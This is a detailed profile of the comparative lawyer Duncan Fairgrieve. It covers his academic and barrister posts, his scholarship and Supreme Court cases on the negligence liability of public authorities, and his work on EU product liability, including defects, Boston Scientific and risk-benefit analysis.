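# Duncan Fairgrieve: his career and his work on state liability, product liability and software

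## Who is Duncan Fairgrieve, and what posts has he held?

Duncan Fairgrieve is a comparative lawyer who works in London and Paris. He is a senior research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), a professor at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, an English barrister and a French avocat. Most of his writing is about when public authorities must compensate people they harm and when manufacturers must compensate people harmed by their products.

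Readers interested in liability for AI will usually come across Fairgrieve through his work on product liability. In 2018 the European Commission appointed him to an expert group on the subject. A year later, according to the French academic directory Univ-Droit's *Duncan Fairgrieve*, he and the Italian law professor Eleonora Rajneri published an article on whether software is a "product" under the European rules. If it is not, someone injured by faulty software cannot use those rules and generally has to prove that somebody was careless. The EU has since settled the question in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), which names software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

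### Tort and defective products

Suppose a kettle explodes and scalds a guest. The kettle's owner has a contract with the shop and can sue under it. The guest has no contract with the shop or the manufacturer, so they have to sue in tort. Tort is the law of civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can award compensation.

Negligence is the most general tort. The guest must show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable manufacturer would have, and that this caused the burns. The duty is easy to establish, since British courts have recognised that manufacturers owe one to consumers since 1932. Proving carelessness can be very hard, because the evidence is in a factory the guest has never seen, and a manufacturer with good quality control may be able to say truthfully that it did everything reasonable and one faulty kettle still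 got through.

Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) removed that obstacle by making producers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The guest has to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. Part 1 of the UK Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act) put the same scheme into British law. It covers death, personal injury and damage to private property above £275, but not the loss of the kettle itself. A claimant can sue the manufacturer, a company that put its own brand on the product, or the importer.

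Liability then depends on whether the product is defective. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what uses were reasonably foreseeable and when it went into circulation. A kettle that bursts in ordinary use is defective, but one that scalds someone who pours it over his own hand is not, so strict liability does not cover every accident. Fairgrieve and Goldberg (2020), in *Product Liability*, a practitioners' textbook, distinguish production defects from design defects. One badly soldered kettle would have a production defect, while a whole model with a poor thermostat would have a design defect. Even a well-built kettle could be defective if it lacked a warning about the maximum fill.

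A comparative lawyer would ask what the guest must prove in Paris and in London, why the answers differ, and whether lawyers in either system can learn from the other. BIICL's profile *Professor Duncan Fairgrieve*, written around 2019 or 2020, lists his fields as comparative administrative law, the comparative law of obligations (roughly, contract and tort) and the methods of comparative law.

Product liability suits this approach unusually well because the national statutes are all based on one European text. *Defect in English law* (2005), a chapter in a book that Fairgrieve edited, discusses a case under the 1987 Act in which the judge seemed to want real guidance from foreign sources, not just added support for a conclusion already reached. The chapter's explanation is that the Act implements a directive, so how other countries' courts have read that directive may bear on what the Act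 means.

### Degrees, posts and the two bars

The fullest account of Fairgrieve's training is *Duncan Fairgrieve KC (Honoris Causa)*, a CV from his London chambers, 1 Crown Office Row, that dates from 2024 or later. He took an LLB at King's College London and a maîtrise (at the time, the French four-year degree) at Paris I, the Sorbonne. He also took an MJur (a taught master's degree mainly for graduates of civil law systems) and a DPhil (Oxford's doctorate) at Brasenose College, Oxford.

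Fairgrieve joined BIICL in 2001 and has been based there since. BIICL is an independent research institute in London, founded in its present form in 1958, that works on public and private international law and comparative law. It runs research projects, events and membership groups, and its journal is the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*.

His titles at BIICL have changed. The chambers CV lists him as Senior Fellow from 2001 onwards, but BIICL's *Henri Texier Prize Awarded to Dr Duncan Fairgrieve*, a 2006 news item, calls him a Research Fellow, so the senior title may well have come later. He directed the institute's Tort Law Centre for at least ten years. The author note to his *Product Liability in Comparative Perspective* lists him in that post in 2005, as does an older BIICL profile, *Duncan Fairgrieve*, from about 2015. More recent profiles omit the post and list him as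 director of the Product Liability Forum, a BIICL membership group that he was already directing in 2005.

He joined the Paris bar in 2002 as an avocat, a French lawyer who both advises clients and pleads for them in court. England has traditionally divided that work between solicitors and barristers. He joined the English bar through the Inner Temple in 2008, according to The Legal 500's *Duncan Fairgrieve KC*, a directory entry with text partly from about 2020. His chambers CV lists a 2007 Court of Appeal case among his significant cases, so he presumably did not act in it as an English barrister. The Legal 500 lists him as an associate tenant at 1 Crown Office Row, and older news items in 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve KC (Hon)* use the phrase "door tenant". Both terms usually describe a barrister who belongs to a set of chambers but does much of his work elsewhere. From 1 Crown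 Office Row, he has acted in several Supreme Court cases on the liability of public authorities.

Fairgrieve is an honorary King's Counsel (KC). The ordinary title, also known as "silk", rewards skill in advocacy, while the honorary one recognises a major contribution to the law of England and Wales "outside practice in the courts", according to the Ministry of Justice press release reprinted in Park Square Barristers' *Full list of new silks announced*. The round it announced produced 101 ordinary silks and eight honorary ones. The monarch makes the award on the advice of the Lord Chancellor, who consults a panel of senior lawyers, judges, civil servants and academics, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New King's Counsel and Honorary King's Counsel welcomed by Lord Chancellor* (2026). Academic lawyers often receive the honorary title. It is evidence of Fairgrieve's standing as a scholar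 but does not show how good an advocate he is. His chambers mark the title as honorary, while the heading of his Legal 500 entry has only "KC".

Sources also differ on when he became an honorary Queen's Counsel. The government announced the honour on 22 December 2021, the date given in BIICL's *Press coverage December 2021* (2021). His chambers published their congratulations in January 2022, and some sources date the honour from that month. The Gazette's *Crown Office* (2022) records the formal appointment, by letters patent of 21 March 2022. The title became "King's Counsel" when the monarch changed that September. According to BIICL's *Professor Duncan Fairgrieve appointed honorary QC*, he received the honour for his comparative law and his work during the pandemic on emergency medicines and Covid-19 vaccines. The vaccine work included a 2021 article in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*,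 written with three co-authors, that supported a special compensation scheme for people injured by the vaccines.

### The chair at Dauphine

Most English-language profiles call him Professor of Comparative Law at Université Paris Dauphine – PSL, as does the university's own page, *Fairgrieve Duncan*. Univ-Droit's entry, which runs to 2025, lists him as "professeur associé". The older BIICL page is the most exact, describing the post as "a fractional professorship as Professeur Associé".

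French universities give this title to people they appoint for a fixed term, often part-time, who commonly keep a main occupation elsewhere. That fits Fairgrieve, who has a research post in London and practises at two bars. The title is not equivalent to the American "associate professor", a rank below full professor. Calling him "professor" is therefore not wrong, but according to the French description his chair is part-time.

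Fairgrieve's Dauphine post probably began between 2012 and about 2015. The author note to Fairgrieve and Lein (2012), in *Extraterritoriality and Collective Redress*, mentions only his BIICL posts, while his BIICL profile of about 2015 includes the Dauphine title. The 2012 note is weak evidence, however, because author notes can omit posts. By 2023 he also held an administrative role as the university's General Representative for its London campus, according to Université Paris Dauphine – PSL's *Neil Logan appointed General Manager of the London Campus*.

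Before Dauphine, he taught at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies. He was maître de conférences there in 2005, and the Legal 500 entry still lists the post about fifteen years later. At most French universities the title belongs to permanent lecturers, but Sciences Po also gives it to outsiders who teach seminars, and he was quite possibly one of them. According to the publisher's page for *Rights and Liberties in France and in the United Kingdom* (Stirn, Fairgrieve and Guyomar, 2006), he also taught public law at Paris I at about the same time.

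### Jersey and evidence on foreign law

Jersey, the largest of the Channel Islands, has its own courts and contract law. Marsh-Smith, in *Reform of Jersey Contract Law*, describes that law as a product of England and France, whose approaches differ markedly. For a promise to bind, for example, English law requires consideration, which is something given in return. Jersey's courts have instead required a *cause*, a French idea closer to a reason for the obligation. Lawyers on the island may therefore have to decide which tradition governs a point before they can state the rule.

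Fairgrieve taught contract law at the Institute of Law in Saint Helier for many years, and his monograph *Comparative Law in Practice: Contract Law in a Mid-Channel Jurisdiction* (2016) came out of that teaching. In *Duncan Fairgrieve, Comparative Law in Practice* (2018), a review of the book, Eleonora Rajneri considers him ideally placed to analyse a hybrid system because he is competent in both common law and civil law. She also wrote the software article with him, so her praise is that of a collaborator. *Another Puzzling Contract Judgment*, a Jersey commentary, offers more independent support. It treats the book's publication as a touchstone of progress towards a more accessible and coherent contract law on the island.

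He also leads a project to draft a restatement of that law. A restatement sets out existing law as ordered rules, which courts may follow but are not bound by as they would be by a statute. Marsh-Smith considers a stronger remedy, a code. The Legal 500 text of about 2020 and the chambers CV of 2024 or later both describe the restatement as in progress, so either the work has been slow or one profile was copied from the other. Not everyone on the island is keen on such changes. *Frozen in Aspic?*, a note by the Jersey law firm Voisin Law, reports that when the restatement of contract law came up at a ceremony, the Bailiff, the island's chief judge, warned against forgetting its legal roots.

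Fairgrieve's double training also allows him to give expert evidence on English, French, European and comparative law. English courts treat foreign law largely as a matter of fact, so a party who relies on French law will normally call an expert to explain it to the judge. His chambers say he has given expert evidence in courts including the English Court of Appeal and Supreme Court, and others in the United States, Canada and elsewhere in Europe, but they do not identify the cases.

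### The general comparative books

The best known of these in France is *Droits et libertés en France et au Royaume-Uni* (2006), which he wrote with Bernard Stirn and Mattias Guyomar, both judges of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The three writers argue that the French and English legal traditions developed differently but have converged in the era of European integration, even though French law looks codified and principled while English law looks pragmatic and based on precedent. Univ-Droit lists a further edition or reissue in 2025.

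The book won the Henri Texier Prize, almost certainly from the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, an academy within the Institut de France. According to BIICL's 2006 news item, the ceremony was held at that academy and the prize was for all three authors. A Henri Texier prize also appears in the academy's own list of awards, *Palmarès 2008* (2008). The profiles of Fairgrieve published by his chambers and BIICL credit the prize to "the French Academy", almost certainly a mistranslation, which most readers will take to mean the Académie française, a separate academy.

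In England his most prominent general book is *Tom Bingham and the Transformation of the Law* (2009), a volume of more than fifty essays in honour of Lord Bingham, who had been the senior judge of the House of Lords. Fairgrieve edited it with Mads Andenas and others. He and Andenas had already edited a volume for another law lord, Lord Slynn, and they later produced *Courts and Comparative Law* (2015), on how judges use foreign law, a subject that recurs throughout his work. BIICL reports that his own work has been cited in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords or Supreme Court, and by a rapporteur public, the member of the Conseil d'État who gives an independent opinion on a case before the judges decide it.

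Profiles give different totals for Fairgrieve's books. BIICL's page from about 2015 gives 18, and its page from 2019 or 2020 gives the same number, although new titles had appeared in between. His chambers CV gives "over 20". Univ-Droit's list has 22 entries, or 20 distinct titles if two later editions are excluded. He edited 14 of those titles, nearly always with others, and wrote or co-wrote the other six. He is the sole author of two, the Jersey monograph and *State Liability in Tort* (2003).

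## What has he written and argued in court about the liability of public authorities?

Fairgrieve's earliest books deal with when someone harmed by a public body can claim damages from it. The harm may come from something the body did, as when police officers knock over a bystander, or from something it failed to do, as when social workers leave a child with violent parents. He edited the collection *Tort Liability of Public Authorities in Comparative Perspective* (2002) with Mads Andenas and John Bell, and published his own study, *State Liability in Tort*, in 2003. He has since worked on the same question as a barrister.

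### The English and French routes

In England a claimant normally sues a public body in the ordinary courts, under the ordinary law of tort. The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey made it a principle that officials who do wrong answer to the same law as any other citizen. The usual claim is in negligence, where the claimant must first show that the public body owed a duty of care. If it did not, the claim fails however careless the staff were, and a judge can strike it out before trial. Claimants can also sue for misfeasance in public office, which covers deliberate or reckless abuse of power, and since 2000 they have been able to sue under the Human Rights Act 1998 for breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights.

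A French claimant goes instead to separate administrative courts, which have developed their own rules. The claimant must prove a *faute*, roughly a failure by the public service to perform as it should, but does not have to establish a duty of care first, so a careless failure to act can be a *faute* as well as a careless act. For some difficult activities, the courts require a *faute lourde*, a serious fault.

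French courts also award compensation without fault in limited cases, chiefly where an authority exposed someone to an exceptional risk or where a lawful decision put an abnormal burden on one person for everybody's benefit. In *Couitéas* (1923), the Conseil d'État held that a landowner was entitled to compensation after the government lawfully refused to send troops to enforce his eviction order because it feared disorder. English tort law has no general rule of this kind.

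### *State Liability in Tort*

Fairgrieve argues that English and French law differ less than they appear to on paper, where France looks much more generous. According to the publisher's description, his book makes two main claims. The first is that a series of House of Lords decisions had made English law more open to claims against public bodies. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), for example, the judges accepted that a council's educational psychologist could owe a duty of care to a pupil whose dyslexia she had missed. The second is that, contrary to the orthodox view, English and French law treat fault, causation, different types of loss and the policy concerns behind the rules in similar ways.

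The second claim had a precedent in Harlow's (1979) London doctoral thesis, *Administrative Liability*, which argued that the two systems looked very different but were very similar. Fairgrieve brought the comparison up to date and added a good deal of evidence. His book may well have grown out of his Oxford doctorate, but neither his chambers CV nor the publisher's description mentions a connection.

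The fullest independent assessment of the book is Hickman's (2004) *Book Reviews* in the *Cambridge Law Journal*. Hickman thinks the book is most valuable for reconstructing French judges' motives. Fairgrieve pieced these together from the opinions of the court's independent advisers, judges' remarks outside court and the work of influential commentators. He found that French lawyers, much like English ones, feared that liability would make officials defensive and drain public funds, and that judges would second-guess difficult decisions.

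He also found that French courts limit compensation at later stages of a claim. They require the damage to be certain, take a tighter view of causation and often award small sums, so a French claimant who proves fault may still recover little. An English claimant whose claim fails may still get something through an ombudsman or a voluntary payment. France had no such tradition. Fairgrieve concludes that the two systems differ less in their results than in their doctrines.

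Hickman disagrees with Fairgrieve mainly about unlawful decisions. In *X v Bedfordshire* (1995), the House of Lords held that a claimant in negligence need not first show that the authority had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Fairgrieve welcomed this because it avoided hard questions about where those powers end. Hickman finds the result unprincipled. He asks whether, if a claimant sought tort damages within a judicial review, the same decision could be *ultra vires* for one purpose and not for the other. He blames Fairgrieve's method, which compares rules that do similar jobs and can miss the procedures and institutions around them.

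He is also unconvinced that English judges should learn from French ways of limiting liability. English judges at least give their policy reasons in published judgments, whereas Fairgrieve had to search for the French judges' reasons. This objection seems strong, since two systems can reach similar results without being equally open about how they do it. English law on *ultra vires* has continued in the direction Fairgrieve preferred. The courts now ask mainly whether a private person would be liable for the same conduct, though that does not remove the inconsistency Hickman describes.

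### *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*

Fairgrieve's other book on the subject, *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, is a manual for lawyers running cases. Fulbrook's *Goats and sewerage*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, credits the first edition to Cherie Booth and Dan Squires. Fairgrieve joined Squires for the second. Its print edition came out on 20 June 2019, according to the publisher's details (Fairgrieve and Squires, 2019), and a chambers notice that July, 1 Crown Office Row's *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities* (2019), described it as just published. Some sources date the second edition to 2021, possibly because of an online release.

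The opening chapters of Fairgrieve and Squires's *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities, Second Edition* cover general matters such as the duty of care, psychiatric harm and human rights claims, and the rest cover public services one by one. In the chapter summaries, they advise courts to ask first whether a claim is "justiciable", or suitable for a judge to decide, and to keep that question separate from the duty of care as far as possible. A dispute over how to divide a health budget might not be justiciable, while a claim over a clerk's failure to pass on a warning would be.

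The social services chapter covers authorities that leave children with abusive families and authorities that remove children on a mistaken suspicion. In some fields, negligence is a fallback. Most claims over badly maintained roads rely on the Highways Act 1980, and prisoners often have better claims in assault or false imprisonment.

*The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities* (2nd edition) acknowledges on its first page that the subject has proved "remarkably resistant" to coherent and stable principles. In a five-star review, the Law Gazette's reviewer agrees, and recommends the book's frequent citation of academic work to practitioners who must argue from inconsistent cases. The reviewer's only complaint about the structure is that planning, the environment, banking and the professions share one chapter.

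### *Robinson*: harm the police caused

Fairgrieve was on the claimants' side in the four Supreme Court cases most relevant here, winning one and losing three. A senior barrister led him each time. Barristers argue their clients' case, so the submissions don't necessarily show what he thinks the law should be.

The win was *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* [2018] UKSC 4. According to Lord Reed's judgment in the UK Supreme Court, a plain-clothes detective saw a young man, Ashley Williams, apparently dealing drugs in a Huddersfield park one afternoon in July 2008. He expected Williams to run, so he called for help and waited. On a moderately busy shopping street, two officers took hold of Williams while two more stood further along to block his escape. Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, had just walked past and was within a yard of him. In the struggle Williams backed into her,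 she fell, and the men fell on top of her.

The trial judge found that the officers had been careless. The detective had not noticed Mrs Robinson, although he accepted that he would have held off if he had seen anyone in danger. The officers could have waited for a safer moment, and the two in reserve were too far away to help at once. The judge still dismissed the claim, because he read *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* as giving the police immunity from negligence claims over their work against crime. In that case, the mother of a serial killer's victim had unsuccessfully sued the police for failing to catch the killer.

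Mrs Robinson lost again in the Court of Appeal. Lady Justice Hallett applied the *Caparo* test, named after a 1990 case about company auditors. It required a claimant to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the defendant was close enough, and that a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". She thought most claims about core police work would fail the last requirement. She also thought that Williams had caused the injury, and that the real complaint was therefore about the officers' failure to stop him. In any case, she saw no carelessness in the arrest.

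In the Supreme Court, Nicholas Bowen QC led David Lemer and Fairgrieve for Mrs Robinson. They argued that public bodies, like everyone else, have a duty not to cause reasonably foreseeable injury to others through positive acts. They said the rule protecting the police covered only failures to protect people from third parties. The police replied that arresting suspects was central to their public function, that Williams had directly caused the injury, and that Mrs Robinson could claim from him or from the state's scheme for victims of crime.

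All five judges found for Mrs Robinson. Lord Reed, with two others agreeing, held that there is no *Caparo* test that applies to every negligence claim. Courts normally follow established categories of duty and ask what is fair, just and reasonable only in novel cases, and this case was not novel. If two shop guards had wrestled a thief into a passer-by, nobody would have thought the duty of care a difficult question, and Lord Reed held that the same principles govern the police. *Hill* had not given the police general immunity. The officers had acted positively by choosing to start an arrest beside a vulnerable pedestrian, and Williams's resistance was the danger they should have guarded against. The court restored the finding of negligence and sent the case back for a judge to assess damages.

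The same reasoning limits claims for failing to prevent harm. Private citizens generally have no duty to rescue strangers, so public authorities generally have none either. Lord Reed quoted a list of exceptions by two academics, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. A defendant may have to protect someone from a danger it did not create if it:

- has assumed responsibility for protecting them
- has prevented somebody else from protecting them
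- has special control over the source of the danger
- has a status that creates an obligation to protect them

Two of the judges reached the same result for different reasons. According to the court's press summary, *Robinson (Appellant) v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (Respondent)* (2018), Lord Mance thought it unrealistic to suggest that policy does not influence courts when they develop an established category of duty. Lord Hughes considered policy the ultimate reason the police owe no duty to victims, witnesses or suspects in how they investigate crime. Lord Reed answered that a court need not discuss policy when existing principles decide the case. If Lord Mance is right, English judgments, which Hickman had admired for their openness, may become a less complete guide to judges' reasons.

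1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve appears in the Supreme Court for the claimant* (2018) calls this approach "Diceyan" because it applies the same law to the state and to private people. It helped Mrs Robinson, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who complains that the state did nothing.

### *Michael*, *Poole* and *Tindall*: harm the authorities failed to prevent

In *Michael and others v Chief Constable of South Wales Police and another* (2015), Bowen led Fairgrieve and Jude Bunting in the UK Supreme Court for the family of Joanna Michael. She had dialled 999 from her home in Cardiff because her former partner had attacked her and said he would come back. A neighbouring force took the call and graded it for an immediate response, but did not pass on his threat to kill her, and South Wales Police downgraded it to a response within an hour. He stabbed her to death about 15 minutes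 after her first call. Her family's lawyers argued that the police assumed responsibility by accepting the call, and that it was inconsistent for ambulance services to owe such a duty when the police did not.

The family lost the negligence claim by five to two, with Lady Hale and Lord Kerr dissenting. The majority held that the police owe their duty to keep the peace to the public at large, not to individuals. They were also unwilling to make the public pay for a crime committed by a third party. The family's separate claim for breach of the right to life could go to trial.

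In *Poole Borough Council v GN* [2019] UKSC 25, a council had housed two children and their mother beside a family it knew to be persistently antisocial. The neighbours harassed them for years, with threats and assaults. Fairgrieve and two others represented the children, led by Lizanne Gumbel QC, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court hearing on local authorities’ liability for child abuse* (2018). The children's lawyers argued that the council had assumed responsibility by investigating and monitoring the children's situation.

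The court's summary, *Poole Borough Council (Respondent) v GN* (2019), records that the judges ruled unanimously against the family. The family had not entrusted their safety to the council, and the council had not accepted responsibility for it. The council also had no legal grounds for the proposed remedy of taking the children from their mother, because she was not the source of the harm. But *Supreme Court gives new guidance on liability of local authorities* (2019), on the UK Human Rights Blog, which Fairgrieve's chambers runs, notes that the judges overruled earlier authority and accepted that a duty might arise in some situations. The judgment came two weeks before the second edition of Fairgrieve's book with Squires, so the printed text can hardly have taken account of it.

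*Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* [2024] UKSC 33 was a closer case. Martin Kendall skidded on black ice before dawn, called the emergency services and began warning other drivers. The police arrived, cleared the debris, took away their own "slow" sign and left the ice as it was. About 20 minutes later another driver skidded on it and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died. Bowen, Fairgrieve and Lemer acted for Tindall's widow. They argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall stopped warning drivers once they arrived.

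The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), but it accepted an important part of the argument. It recognised for the first time that someone who intervenes can be liable for stopping another person's rescue or warning, if the intervener knew or ought to have known that this might happen. The police saw Kendall only as a crash victim, and nothing suggested that they should have realised he was warning traffic.

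In Doughty Street Chambers' *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)*, Bowen calls this a loss on a narrow factual basis and says the judges agreed with his team on all the main legal issues. He has a good point about the new principle, and the judges also disapproved a 1997 decision that had protected the coastguard after it sent other rescuers to the wrong place and four children died. But his summary is generous to his own side, because the court rejected the widow's arguments based on assumed responsibility, control and status. Bowen concedes that the status argument could not have succeeded unless the court departed from *Michael*, which he and Fairgrieve had lost nine years earlier.

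## What has he contributed to the law on defective products?

Fairgrieve both writes and litigates on defective products, as he does on public authorities. According to his chambers, 1 Crown Office Row, he has worked on many of the landmark product cases in England and France, involving medicines, medical devices, chemicals, yachts, cars and tobacco. His chambers CV does not name these cases, and none of the ten significant cases it lists concerns a defective product. Readers of his academic work might like to know whether he usually acts for injured people or for manufacturers, but the CV does not show this.

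### The Product Liability Forum

Fairgrieve directs BIICL's Product Liability Forum, which was launched in 2004 after a series of events on product liability attracted a good deal of interest. According to its web page, *Product Liability Forum*, the group brings together lawyers from private practice and industry, academics, regulators, business managers, consumer representatives and public servants to discuss law and policy on product liability, product safety and mass torts, which are claims by large numbers of people harmed in the same way. His textbook relies on the Forum's database of European judgments for cases such as a Spanish ruling on an exploding lemonade bottle.

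BIICL describes the Forum as independent and even-handed, and denies that it is a lobby group. The events BIICL lists give that claim some support, because they have involved lawyers for both companies and claimants. The Forum has held four joint meetings since 2020 with the IADC, an international association of lawyers who mainly defend companies, and some other events had sponsors. But a lawyer from Hausfeld, a firm best known for acting for claimants, helped to open a discussion of access to justice in July 2022. In November 2023 the Forum also held an event with the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.

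### One directive, many readings

Fairgrieve edited *Product Liability in Comparative Perspective* (2005) soon after the Forum began. The 1985 Directive had given every member state the same definition of a defect, and several of the book's chapters show how differently lawyers understood it. Fairgrieve and Goldberg (2020) draw on four of these chapters in *The Requirement of a Defect*, a chapter of their textbook.

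Hans-Claudius Taschner, the European Commission official who had drafted the Directive, insisted that liability was strict for every kind of defect. He recalled that the member states had overwhelmingly refused to treat design defects differently from manufacturing defects. He argued that if negligence rules applied to designs, defence lawyers would try to turn every case into a design case. Lenze explained that German courts had still brought back the separate categories, and that liability in Germany remained strict in practice only for manufacturing defects.

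Van Dam's chapter covered a Dutch patient who caught HIV from a blood transfusion. No test could have detected the virus at the time, but an Amsterdam court found the blood defective because the public expected it to be free of HIV. Geraint Howells, an English scholar who has often written with Fairgrieve, thought the definition of a defect was so open that it allowed almost any interpretation.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces the disagreement to a political compromise in which industry accepted the name "strict liability" and, in return, the Directive took on features of negligence law, such as judging a product as of the time it reached the market. If Wagner is right, Taschner was defending a purer form of strict liability than the member states had passed.

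The Commission had to report on the Directive every five years. Its third report, published on 14 September 2006, took account of two studies the Commission had ordered, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*. The Commission conceded that no member state's courts had finally settled whether judges could weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

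Howells and Fairgrieve (2007) responded to the Commission's review in *Rethinking Product Liability*, published in the *Modern Law Review*. The full title calls this rethinking "a missing element" in the review, so they apparently wanted the Commission to reconsider the Directive itself as well as report on how it was working. Wagner's history suggests that they had a point, since he finds no serious push for reform in any of the five-yearly reports before digital products made the question unavoidable. *Is product liability still a global problem?* (2007), which they also wrote that year, is a brief overview of what had changed in Europe and elsewhere over almost twenty years.

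Fairgrieve later joined seven other authors, including Howells, on a chapter about the Directive in Piotr Machnikowski's *European Product Liability* (2016). The chapter covers the Directive's disputed drafting and the Commission's reviews. In *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product* (2021), Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues cite it for the point that most national statutes do not divide defects into types but courts do. Judges ask what safety consumers may expect when a product is badly made, and also use other tests, such as comparing risks with benefits, when the design is poor or the warning inadequate. Lenze had described this approach in Germany, and by then it was common more widely in Europe.

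### Proving that a product was defective

Someone hurt when a product breaks often cannot explain why it broke. Fairgrieve and Goldberg argue in their textbook that strict liability should not require the injured person to give that explanation.

Fairgrieve and Goldberg criticise *Foster v Biosil* (2000), in which a woman sued over two silicone breast implants, one of which had ruptured. The judge, Cherie Booth QC, held that the claimant had to prove both the rupture and its cause. They object that this leads the court into questions such as how many other implants in the batch were unsafe. Those questions are central to a negligence claim, but the Directive was supposed to make them unnecessary. They think a claimant should have to prove only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury.

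Foreign cases supported their argument. A French court found for a claimant hurt when the glass in a fireplace exploded for no known reason, and a Belgian judge treated the explosion of a fizzy drink bottle as evidence of a defect. The English Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), which concerned the handlebar of a mountain bike, and again in 2017, in a case about a motorcycle whose front brake had seized. By the time the third edition appeared, English law also supported their argument.

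### The *Boston Scientific* ruling

In March 2015, the EU's Court of Justice gave its first guidance on the meaning of "defect", in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. A defibrillator gives the heart a shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Boston Scientific had found that some of its devices belonged to groups with a raised risk of failure, which for the pacemakers was 17 to 20 times the normal rate. The company wrote to doctors, surgeons replaced the devices, and the patients' health insurers sued for the cost.

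Nobody had shown that the devices the surgeons removed were faulty, so the manufacturer seemed to have a good defence. The court held that heart patients are especially vulnerable, so they are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. If a group of such products has a potential defect, a court may class every product in the group as defective without examining each one. The judges thought this was a fair way to share the risks of modern technology between producers and the people they injure.

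The insurers also had to show damage of a kind the Directive covers, which does not normally include damage to the defective product itself. The law firm Hunton explains that the court read "damage caused by personal injuries" broadly, so compensation must cover whatever is necessary to restore the safety the patient was entitled to expect, including a replacement device. Courthouse News reported that the manufacturer, which had advised replacing the pacemakers, could therefore be liable for the cost.

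In *European Product Liability after Boston Scientific* (2017), Fairgrieve and the barrister Marcus Pilgerstorfer assessed the ruling's approach to causation, its principle of "full and proper" compensation and its description of a defect as an "abnormal potential for damage". The last phrase caused the most trouble because nearly every medicine or implant has some potential to do damage, and claimants could argue that this potential was itself a defect.

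Fairgrieve's own view is clearest in the textbook, where he and Goldberg say they think the ruling points to wider liability than the Directive seemed to allow and has caused considerable uncertainty. They support the limits that Mrs Justice Andrews set in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about artificial hips whose metal surfaces shed tiny particles as they rubbed together. She held that a normal risk of normal use is not a defect.

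If a drug's tendency to cause a side effect counted as the defect, a patient who proved causation would have almost nothing left to prove. Producers would also lose much of the development risk defence, which protects them when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The limit seems sensible because a pacemaker 17 times more likely to fail than other pacemakers is abnormal, whereas the particles came from all artificial hips of that type.

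Other courts have been cautious too. Kennedys' *German Federal Court decision on interpretation of a defect* describes a later German decision as further eroding the ruling. In 2017 a court in Poznań, Poland, declined to find a defect in a defibrillator that repeatedly gave unnecessary shocks. Santos Silva and colleagues call that judgment highly controversial.

### Weighing risks against benefits

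Some good medicines seriously harm a few of the people who take them. If a court is allowed to weigh risks against benefits, it can find that such a medicine is as safe as people are entitled to expect because it helps far more patients than it harms. A court that considers only safety may be more likely to find it defective.

English judges have taken both positions. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, and that it was irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned the steel shaft of an artificial hip, Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that nobody can sensibly expect a medical product to be risk-free. He allowed courts to consider cost, avoidability and the balance of risks and benefits, and the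 judge in *Gee* agreed.

Fairgrieve and Goldberg welcome this as clarifying English law on medicines. They see consumer expectations and risk-benefit analysis as complementary, but do not think English courts need to copy the detailed American version, which asks whether a safer design would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. The legal scholar J. Eisler has objected that the new English test is too flexible to guide courts. The objection is fair, because a claimant cannot easily predict which factors a judge will find important.

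For the 2021 comparative article, eleven authors reviewed each country's statutes, judgments and scholarship to compare how different countries deal with the same issue. Ten of them, including Fairgrieve, belonged to the Commission's expert group on product liability, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They covered Austria, the Netherlands, England and Wales, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Spain. The title refers to thirteen legal systems, presumably counting England and Wales as two.

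They found that courts often weigh risks against benefits but seldom say so. English courts do it openly, German courts support it for design defects, and French courts use it for medicines. In 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, considered the death of a young woman from a blood clot, allegedly caused by her contraceptive pill. A lower court had ruled out a defect because the leaflet mentioned the danger. The Cour de cassation held that the judges should also have asked whether the seriousness and frequency of clots outweighed the pill's benefits. The test therefore does not always favour the manufacturer. In 2012 and 2013, the same court had refused to let lower courts clear a hepatitis B vaccine of being defective solely because its benefits exceeded its risks.

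Scandinavian lawyers reach similar results through the idea of a "system error", a risk that is unavoidable, generally known and generally accepted, such as the harm alcohol does. A producer is not liable for such a risk. Most Austrian scholars reject risk-benefit analysis or do not discuss it in depth, and Austria's Supreme Court dismissed a producer's argument that a warning sign would have spoiled the look of its product. But the court does consider a product's benefits when nobody can remove its risks. The authors conclude that a supposedly uniform law protects consumers more in some countries than in others, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

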